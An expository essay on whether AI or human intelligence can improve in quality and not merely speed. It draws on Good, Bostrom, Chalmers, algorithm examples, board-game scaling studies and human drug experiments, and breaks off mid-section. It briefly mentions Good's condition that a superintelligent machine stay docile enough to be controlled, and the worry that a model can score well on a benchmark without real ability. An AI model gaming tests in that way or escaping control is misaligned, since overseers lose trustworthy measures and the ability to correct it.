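# Can intelligence be designed to be smarter, and not only faster?

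## The question and the terms it uses

Engineers who want a more capable thinking machine can try to make it finish the same thinking sooner, or they can try to make it think better. Since the early 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have touched on whether anyone can deliberately build a system that thinks better than any existing mind, and the question is still open.

Suppose two people have to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The first does all 999 additions, ten times faster than anyone else could. The second notices that 1 and 1,000 make 1,001, as do 2 and 999, and that the list holds 500 such pairs, so the answer is 500 times 1,001, or 500,500. If the list grows to a million numbers, the first person needs about a thousand times as long, while the second still needs only one multiplication.

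The first person's advantage is speed, which is how soon a system finishes a given piece of thinking using the same method. The second person's advantage is quality, which is how good a system's thinking is when time and other resources are fixed, including which problems it can solve at all in feasible time. The fast adder might well finish first on a short enough list, so a right answer alone does not show which advantage produced it, and a fair test has to control time and resources.

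General intelligence is ability that carries over to many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, so knowing one trick about sums is not enough. Psychologists estimate it in people with a statistical factor called g, but researchers dispute whether people have a single ability of this kind and whether the idea applies to machines at all.

### Good's argument

The usual starting point is an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first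 such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument starts with a machine that already exists, and leaves out how people, who are by definition less capable designers, could build the first one. The definition makes the machine better than any person at design, but it does not guarantee that a much better machine is possible. Even the most skilled engineer cannot build a heat engine that beats the limit set by thermodynamics, and intelligence might have a limit of its own a little above the first ultraintelligent machine.

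The 1965 paper has only one sentence that comes close to supporting the step from human level to ultraintelligence. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He gave no derivation for the figure. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had described a similar progression. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, one with that of a baby Newton or better. In both papers the more intelligent machines cost more, and the 1962 paper links the lizard's handicap to its small brain. Good also suggested that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could improve itself by becoming larger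 or by acquiring new equipment. He seems to have assumed that more machinery would think better, which leaves open what a designer would have to change, other than size, to get better thinking.

He did see the difficulty. In a note to the 1962 essay he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as a business can when it grows too large, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, among them that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", in which case the main hope of an explosive development in science would lie with "specially bred men and women". He called it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. This was a bet, and he gave no argument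 for the odds. (His dates did badly: he guessed 1978 in the first essay, and in the second he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.)

Good warned that he had no blueprint to offer and described his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer". Most of the 1965 paper concerns memory and meaning in the brain. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units, and that it would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. That guess has held up well as an account of how people would come to build capable machines. He offered no guess about how the later machines, designed by machines, would work, writing only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

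He noted that in chess a computer has the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and a person has the advantage in imagination. But much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, because ideas that take an amateur some imagination are routine for a master. If that is right, part of what looks like better thinking consists of methods that somebody has already worked out and stored, which a fast machine can also run. This is a reason to be careful about crediting a system with a good idea that it may only have been given.

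The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a name to the quantity that Good left open. *Superintelligence 6*, one of a series of reading-group guides to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with that effort. The rate at which intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Good's reasoning concerns optimization power, since a smarter machine brings more effective effort to design. His only comment on recalcitrance was the remark about double the cost. Suppose optimization power doubles with each generation of machines. If recalcitrance also doubles, intelligence grows at a constant rate, with no explosion. If recalcitrance triples, growth slows, even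 though each machine is a better designer than the one before.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

Bostrom also distinguished three ways in which a mind could be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted on the website organism.earth, is an emulation (a working simulation of a particular brain) that runs ten thousand times faster than the biological original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that rate would give the emulation about 50,000 hours of thinking, or nearly six years without sleep, so the arithmetic is roughly right. But the thesis would be the same one that theoriginal person would have written, given those years.

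A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gaps between humans and other animals, and between people with and without a certain cognitive capability. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds a condition from Bostrom's book that the system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind, which rules out a machine that produces one profound answer every thousand years.

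The reading-group guide illustrates the scheme with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Its author doubts that the collective form is a separate kind of improvement, since organising many minds looks like a means to faster or better work. The guide also notes that the forms scale differently. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person would. Nobody knows how to make the same calculation for quality, because it is unclear what it means to multiply the quality of thinking by ten.

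Readers of the guide debated whether more minds produce proportionately more results. One commenter counted significant advances in science and technology from four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the way scientific findings are organised and spread. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and a researcher on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) said each of his experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. The count was not available online to check. As one participant conceded, both explanations fit the facts. Both sides assumed that adding scientists does not add insight in proportion, which is reason enough to keep the collective form separate from the quality form.

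Bostrom's strongest reasons for expecting machines to surpass humans concern speed. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. Machines can also have more components than a skull can hold. People can copy a program as often as they like and edit it without destroying the original. Copying produces more minds of the same quality, while editing could produce better ones, but only if the editor knows what to change.

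Bostrom thinks, however, that each form could eventually produce the others. He says the three differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do for itself, but share the same "indirect reach", because a fast enough mind, or a sufficiently large and well-organised group of minds, could try to invent a better one. Speed would then be enough in the long run, but only if thinking of human quality, given enough time, can design something better than itself, which is the point in dispute.

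### Chalmers's labels

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into numbered premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), and his terms are still used. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument goes from AI to AI+, then from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports the first step, which Good left unsupported, by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

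He also stipulates that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. Without that rule, anyone with a human-level program could get from AI to AI+ by buying a faster computer. With it, faster hardware affects only how soon the later steps arrive.

The difference is easiest to see in what Chalmers calls the speed explosion, an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that human-level machines take over the design of computer chips and that chip speed doubles after every two years of work, counted in the designers' own time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total is

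2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Speed would therefore pass every finite bound within four years if physics allowed it. Chalmers gets his most dramatic scenario by adding that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, but either explosion, in speed or in intelligence, could happen without the other. Without the gain in intelligence, the machines become immensely fast but have no better ideas than the first generation. If intelligence still grows by 10 per cent but speed doesn't double, each generation takes two years, and a tenfold gain in intelligence takes close to half a century, though it is unclear what such a gain would be.

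Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to every system, though he acknowledges that many people reject this idea. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so he can set aside whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything. His definition of AI++ does not require the system to be fast, whereas Bostrom's quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a human mind.

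### Terms for machines and for people

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, through many small changes that improve the model's results on examples or tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare models. A common worry is that a model can score well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to test. Good raised a similar problem in chess, where a program might beat a grandmaster merely by using a stored opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces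 on the back rank before each game so that memorised openings would be useless.

The question also covers human enhancement, because it is the only other field in which people have deliberately tried to raise general intelligence. Its successes and failures, whether through practice, schooling, drugs or genes, are therefore the only direct comparison for what AI developers are attempting.

Results from that work usually come in IQ points. Test makers set the scale so that the population's average score is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in fifty scores above 130. A gain of 15 points would lift an average person above roughly 84 per cent of the population. An IQ score is a person's standing relative to other people, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the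 intelligence of a score of 70. The scale also stops working at the top, where there are too few people to compare with, so it cannot measure how far beyond the cleverest human an AI++ would be.

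## What it means to be smarter rather than faster

### Vinge's dog

The best-known example of speed without quality comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in which the computer scientist and science fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that it would ever arrive at human insight. The fast dog would have the same thoughts as any other dog, only sooner, so if some problems are beyond any dog, speeding up the dog will not solve them.

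The AI researcher Toby Walsh later used the dog example to argue against a technological singularity, another name for Good's intelligence explosion. Proponents often cite the increasing speed of silicon, and Walsh replies in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which he doubts a higher clock speed can replace. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and disputed only the step from fast hardware to runaway intelligence. The dog example weakens that step, but it doesn't rule out a mind with a better design. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes this point, suggesting that a machine with more powerful mental representations (ways of encoding a problem) could surpass human intelligence in quality.

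In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) defends speed by pointing out that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a person who thought faster would get a higher IQ. This is true of the tests, but a timed score mixes speed with quality of thinking, and a psychologist can investigate which of them raised it by testing again without the limit. The argument also gives little reason to think that speed would make a dog smarter, since the dog would fail the test with or without a time limit.

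Yampolskiy also objects that nobody has done the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and some people with much of their brain missing have nearly normal abilities. He guesses that a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game of chess. Until someone can simulate a dog's brain accurately, he considers the argument speculation. That is fair, but his own guess is speculation too. His dog would also have an advantage over Vinge's, because lessons from someone who already plays chess would give it new methods as well as more time.

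He adds that an Intel 286, a computer processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. This example works because live speech has to be processed as it arrives, and because somebody else has written a speech recognition program for the processor to run. Nobody can load a chess program into a dog, but a person can follow written instructions, which leads to a much stronger objection.

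### The universality objection

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can read any other Turing machine's rules from its own tape and imitate that machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person following rules with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

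It follows that a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation, including every step of a superintelligent program. If thinking is computation, a smarter machine can't think anything that a person couldn't eventually work through by hand, so "smarter" reduces to "faster". Yampolskiy notes that some experts treat the human level as special because of the thesis, and that whether anyone can prove it remains in dispute. The thesis also explains the difference between dogs and people. People can follow written rules, which dogs can't, and there may be no further step of that kind above people.

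The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. If so, a machine could outdo them only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't support a claim this strong, because someone could execute a program by hand for a million years, doing every step correctly, without understanding what any of it was for.

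The pencil-and-paper version also has a gap, because the person needs the program. They could look for it by trying every possible list of rules, starting with the shortest, but each extra symbol multiplies the number of lists, so the search would take far longer than a lifetime. A defender of the objection can answer that the person has unlimited time. The disagreement is then about whether a difference that disappears only with unlimited time is a real difference in intelligence.

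### What a better method is worth

The assignment problem gives a sense of the amounts of time involved. A manager has n workers and n jobs, and knows what each worker would charge for each job. Every worker must get exactly one job, and the manager wants the lowest total cost. The obvious method is to try every way of matching workers to jobs. Any of the n workers can do the first job, any of the remaining n − 1 can do the second, and so on, so the number of matchings is

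n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 2 × 1

For n = 20 this is about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that checks a billion matchings a second needs about 77 years.

Suppose the manager buys a computer that is 1,000 times faster. In the same 77 years, it can check about 2.4 × 10^21 matchings. That is enough for 22 workers, who have 1.1 × 10^21 possible matchings, so the extra speed lets the manager add two workers. With 23 workers there are 2.6 × 10^22 matchings, which would take more than 800 years to check.

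There is a much better way, usually called the Hungarian method. Here are the prices for three workers:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 6 |

If Ann lowers all her prices by 2, every matching becomes cheaper by 2, because Ann does exactly one job in each of them. The cheapest matching stays the cheapest. The manager can therefore subtract the smallest number in each row (2, 2 and 1) and then, for the same reason, the smallest number in each column (0, 0 and 5):

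| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ann can now do job 2, Ben job 1 and Cat job 3 for a total of zero. None of the prices is negative, so no other matching can cost less. At the original prices this matching costs 2 + 2 + 6 = 10, and finding it didn't require checking the other five. Larger tables usually need more rounds of adjustment, but good versions of the method need only about n³ steps for n workers, or 8,000 for 20. A person doing one step every five seconds would finish in about 11 hours, while the computer that tries every matching would need about 77 years.

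The universality objection is correct in the sense that trying every matching would eventually give the right answer, but quality includes which problems a system can solve in feasible time. With 100 workers, trying everything means checking about 10^158 matchings, while the better method takes a million steps, and no plausible increase in speed will make up the difference.

A fast human mind could spend some of its 77 years looking for a shortcut instead of checking matchings. This is the kind of thing Bostrom has in mind when he says that speed could eventually produce quality. If the mind found a shortcut, its speed would have given it time to search, but the new method would have solved the problem.

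A better method also has to exist. Walsh makes a separate argument from computational complexity, the study of how many steps problems require. Even exponential improvement can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster, and no improvement will solve undecidable problems, for which no program gives a correct answer in every case. The assignment problem supports his argument as far as speed is concerned. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the manager would have to wait 20 years for one fast enough to handle those two extra workers.

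His argument has less force against quality, because a better method can sometimes change how fast the difficulty grows. But for some problems, no such method is known. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, resembles the assignment problem and also has a factorial number of candidate answers. Nobody has found an exact method whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n, and most computer scientists believe none exists. On large problems of this kind, even a superintelligence might have to accept approximate answers, and Walsh expects that for some problems it would not find good approximations either. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve the unsolvable, since plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. That seems right, but nobody knows how many of the problems people care about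 have an undiscovered shortcut.

### How far thinking time can replace training

Board games let researchers measure how much time a better method is worth. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search looks ahead through possible continuations. The program learns by playing against itself. More training improves the network, and a larger search examines more continuations before each move, so an experimenter can vary training and search separately.

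*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots at various stages of training. The snapshots played each other, and the best also played a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. On the 9 × 9 board, a player with ten times as much training compute was just as strong with about a fifteenth of the compute during play.

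So over a certain range, thinking time substitutes for training. This surprised Jones, who had expected compute during play to help much less than the same amount of compute during training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

The exchange stops when the search is down to a single node, because the player then relies on the network's immediate judgement and has no search left to cut. Jones also let trained players use searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. Each player's strength followed an S-shaped curve, so beyond a certain point more searching brought little improvement. A search large enough to examine every continuation would let even a useless network play perfectly. But a 9 × 9 board has 81 cells, each empty or holding one of two colours, which allows up to 4 × 10^38 arrangements, so this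 would be the 77-year method again on a larger scale.

Jones also found that strength rose smoothly with compute. A sudden jump might have meant that a network had achieved some key insight. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The same odds hold in a toy game where one player draws twice as many random numbers as the other and the highest number wins. Jones suggested, cautiously, that compute may simply give a player a larger pool of strategies to pick from. If so, none of the networks made a leap like the one from trying every matching to the Hungarian method. But they all learned by the same algorithm, so the experiment could not show what a better learning algorithm would do.

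This was a small experiment, with about 500 hours of training on ordinary graphics cards, and Jones warned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex. Later work on board games has added only limited evidence. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a new equation to Jones's measurements of strength against search, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still cites Jones for the trade-off between training and play. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They calculated that if the same rule held for chess and Go, the original AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times larger. They were not sure that it did hold, since those games are much bigger. A larger network also needs more compute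 for every position, which can be decisive when the player has a time limit. A player with better judgement may therefore be slower, and a comparison that ignores time will favour the larger network.

### Whether teaching closes the gap

Another objection is that although some minds find better methods, the gap between them and other minds cannot be permanent. On this view, any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, and if a machine could not explain its answer to people even in principle, there would be no reason to call the answer intelligent.

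The evidence for the first premise comes from people teaching other people, who have much the same kind of brain. No teacher, however good, has taught a dog to play chess. Following an idea is also much easier than finding it. Most people can learn the trick of subtracting from rows and columns in a few minutes, but few would have invented it. Even if the premise is true, being able to learn a better mind's ideas one at a time does not make someone able to come up with them.

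Still, researchers can test whether people can learn ideas from a machine that outplays them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's network represents each position in a line of play as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

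They then tested whether each candidate was teachable and novel, and kept fewer than one in fifty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. They used an earlier version that initially chose the final version's move less than 20 per cent of the time. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

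The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
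| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the defence of Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen four moves later. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination seems to have been new, and it goes against the usual advice about the value of the pieces.

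So people at the top of their field can learn something from a machine that is better than they are. How much they learned is much less clear, because the study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might come partly from learning to expect strange moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. Some puzzles may also have been harder than others.

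The selection of concepts matters more to the objection. The researchers kept only concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn, so their results can't show that people could learn the rest. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the 97.6 per cent rejected doesn't measure how much is unteachable. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time, and after the lessons they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues think that unlimited time might have yielded deeper insights, but nobody has tried it.

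Some evidence suggests that the more advanced parts of a chess network are harder to put into human terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be identified with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its superior play. This may mean that the network uses ideas people don't have, or only that it stores familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read. In either case a teacher would have more translating to do, and the argument again depends heavily on the condition "given enough time".

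### Two working tests

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, lists as a project for further research a measure of general intelligence that separates quality from speed. Two simpler tests are very useful for particular tasks.

One system is smarter than another, at least on a given kind of problem, if it does better on unseen problems of that kind when both have the same time, compute, memory, tools and information. Compute has to be equal as well as time because faster hardware gets through more steps in an hour. Earlier training does not count against these limits, just as a grandmaster's years of study are not deducted from the chess clock. There is no agreed way to equalise compute between a person and a machine, so a tester comparing them has to settle for equal time or equal cost and say which was used.

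The tester then gives the weaker system far more time to see whether the gap closes. If 15 times as much thinking is enough, as in the middle of Jones's range, the better system's advantage is real, but faster hardware could achieve the same result. If the weaker system levels off below the stronger one, extra time cannot close the gap. The time required may also grow very quickly as the problems get harder, so the tester should try several levels of difficulty. With five workers, trying every matching takes 120 checks and the better method takes about 125 steps, so the two look equally good. With 20 workers, trying every matching takes 77 years longer than the better method.

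The tester also has to decide what the weaker system may do with the extra time. If it may study or invent new methods, it could close the gap by becoming a better thinker, which would not show that speed and quality are the same thing. Language models often use the extra time to make many attempts at the same problem, as in the measure called pass@k, but a correct attempt is useful in practice only if someone can pick it out from the wrong ones. No finite test can prove that a gap is permanent, because a gap that remains after a thousand times as much thinking might close at a million times. The tester should therefore report the largest multiple tried.

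## Experiments that separate speed from ability in people

People who score higher on intelligence tests also tend to react faster, even on tasks so easy that almost everyone gets them right. If faster brains make people more intelligent, then speed and quality are harder to separate than the assignment problem suggests, and faster hardware might produce better thinking.

### The correlation

*Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) reviews a century of attempts to measure the link between speed and intelligence. In one common task, a person watches a set of lights and presses the button beside whichever one comes on. Speed on this task typically correlates with intelligence at 0.2 to 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rises to 0.4 to 0.5 when people have to decide whether two letters, such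 as "A" and "a", have the same name. It is also about 0.5 when speed is measured by inspection time, the shortest time two lines can be shown for a person to tell which is longer. A correlation of 0.5 means that differences in speed statistically account for a quarter of the variation in intelligence scores. The link is well established, and *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of it covering 172 studies and 53,542 people.

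Such simple tasks leave little room for a better method, but reaction times on them depend on motivation, attention and willingness to risk a mistake as well as on speed. Many researchers now allow for differences in caution with a mathematical model in which evidence for each answer builds up until it reaches a threshold. A cautious person has a higher threshold and answers later. The rate at which the evidence builds up, called the drift rate, also correlates with ability at about 0.5. However, a high drift rate could come from taking in more evidence per second or from taking in better evidence, so even this measure may mix speed with quality.

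Time limits on intelligence tests can inflate the correlation between test scores and reaction times, because the scores then partly measure speed. Suppose two people could each solve all 30 puzzles in a test, but one needs a minute per puzzle and the other needs 90 seconds. With a limit of 30 minutes, the first scores 30 and the second scores 20.

The time limit on reasoning tests doesn't seem to explain the whole link between reaction speed and scores. In a sample of 200 young adults, reaction times in a version of the lights task correlated at 0.42 with scores on a timed reasoning test. After a statistical correction for the time limit, the correlation was still 0.32. Nearly all of what remained came from the extra time people needed when they had more options to choose between. Basic reaction speed, with that extra time taken out, correlated with reasoning at only 0.07. So reasoning ability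 may be linked to speed at making decisions rather than to a general quickness of the brain.

### Speeding people up with nicotine

A correlation can't show that speed causes intelligence, so Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tried to change speed directly with nicotine skin patches. The experiment was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the people running the sessions knew whether a patch contained nicotine or a placebo. Each participant came in twice, a week apart, and received nicotine one day and the placebo the other. On both days, they did a memory task and a set of pattern puzzles before the patch went on, and another set of each later in the day.

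In the memory task, a person sees a short list of items and then decides whether another item was on it. The researchers measured reaction times and used scalp electrodes to time the P3, a brain wave that appears roughly a third of a second after someone sees something relevant to the task. The P3 was a good choice because an earlier experiment by Schubert's group had found a correlation of 0.78 between intelligence and the timing of such later brain waves, as Mashburn and colleagues describe.

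*Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports the experiment's results for 47 participants. Nicotine shortened reaction times (p = .026) and the delay before the P3 (p = .010), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine did nothing. The difference in intelligence scores was not statistically significant (p = .078). Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that structural properties of the brain affect both.

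That conclusion seems too strong. By their own estimates, nicotine accounted for 8 per cent of the variance in reaction times and 5 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores, so its effect on intelligence scores was not much smaller. The test statistic also has no sign, so we can't tell from the p-value alone whether scores were higher or lower under nicotine.

The experiment also had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect of modest size. A rough calculation gives an 80 per cent chance, with this many people, of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations of the within-person differences, which is about four IQ points if puzzle scores correlate at 0.8 from one day to the next. If the true effect was as large as the one in the data, the chance of a significant result was only a little over 40 per cent.

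A gain of four IQ points would be a lot to expect from a nicotine patch. If nicotine raises people's speed by a third of a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of 0.5 exists because speed causes intelligence, scores should rise by a sixth of a standard deviation, or 2.5 IQ points. Detecting that gain with 80 per cent power would take about 115 participants on the same assumptions. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect of speed on intelligence, but it could easily have missed the small effect that a speed theory would predict.

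### Higher scorers who take longer

Schirner and colleagues studied how long people spend on hard problems when they have no time limit. They used data on 1,176 adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. The participants had taken an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles, arranged from easy to hard. They had also taken two simple speed tests, on which people with higher general intelligence were faster, as usual (correlations of 0.43 and 0.25).

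On the puzzles, by contrast, people who solved more took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72. This could be because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so only the better solvers reach the hardest puzzles, which take the longest. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles and more slowly on the other sixteen.

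Lucky guesses may explain part of this result. The puzzles are multiple-choice, and a weak solver who gets a hard one right is more likely to have guessed, which is quick. Higher scorers were faster on the simple tests, so the result doesn't mean that they had slower brains. The time someone spends on a hard puzzle depends on how much thinking they do as well as how fast they do it, and higher scorers probably considered more possibilities before they answered. The test had no time limit, but lower scorers usually didn't take as long, so the result doesn't show whether more time would have helped them.

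To find out what in the brain might cause this pattern, the researchers built a simulated brain network for each of 650 participants. Each network had 379 regions, connected according to a scan of that person's wiring. In every region, one population of neurons excites others and one inhibits them. An algorithm adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition on each long-range connection until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together as it did in a scan of the person's brain activity.

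The researchers then connected each network to a small decision circuit, in which two groups of neurons gather evidence for two options and suppress each other until one group wins. The circuit generally took longer to decide, but made fewer mistakes, when its inputs were weak and well synchronised than when they were stronger and less synchronised. Weaker inputs also made the information held in the circuit's working memory harder to disrupt. This would help on a hard puzzle, where a person has to hold on to one part of the answer while working out another, but it would be a handicap on an easy task that only calls for a quick response.

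In real people, the link between brain synchrony and behaviour is much weaker than the simulation might suggest. Across individuals, the average synchrony between brain regions correlated with time per correct answer at just 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation, and it did not correlate significantly with general intelligence. Schirner and colleagues found some much larger correlations when they sorted the participants into groups and compared the group averages, but averaging removes most of the individual differences that the theory has to explain.

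A simulation can show that a mechanism could produce a pattern, but not that real brains use it. The networks have thousands of adjustable parameters, and Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that a potentially infinite number of other mechanisms could fit the same data. The simulated circuit also only chose between two options and never solved a pattern puzzle. The researchers did not change anyone's synchrony, so it could be a cause of careful thinking, a consequence of it, or a side effect of something else. An experiment that altered synchrony and then measured untimed problem-solving would be much stronger evidence.

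### More effort and worse moves

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil, three prescription drugs that students and office workers take in the hope of thinking better. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each took all three drugs and a placebo, one per session, in four sessions at least a week apart, without knowing which they were taking. The experiment is unusually useful because it measured how hard people worked separately from how well they worked. Other evidence on such drugs is mixed.

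The participants solved knapsack problems, in which a person has to fill a bag with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 kg | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 kg | 7 | 1.4 |

An obvious rule is to keep adding whichever item has the most value per kilogram. Under this rule, A goes in first and then nothing else fits, so the bag is worth 9. The best answer is B and C, worth 14. The real problems had 10 or 12 items, and the researchers graded their difficulty from 0 to 4 by how many items a person has to choose correctly before the obvious rule gives the rest of the best answer. This example has a difficulty of 1, because once B is in the bag, the rule leads to C.

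Bowman and colleagues measured effort by the time spent on each problem and the number of times a participant moved an item into or out of the bag. They measured the quality of effort by the average gain in value per move.

| | Extra time | Extra moves | Quality per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 | lower |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 | lower |
| Modafinil | 9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) | lower |

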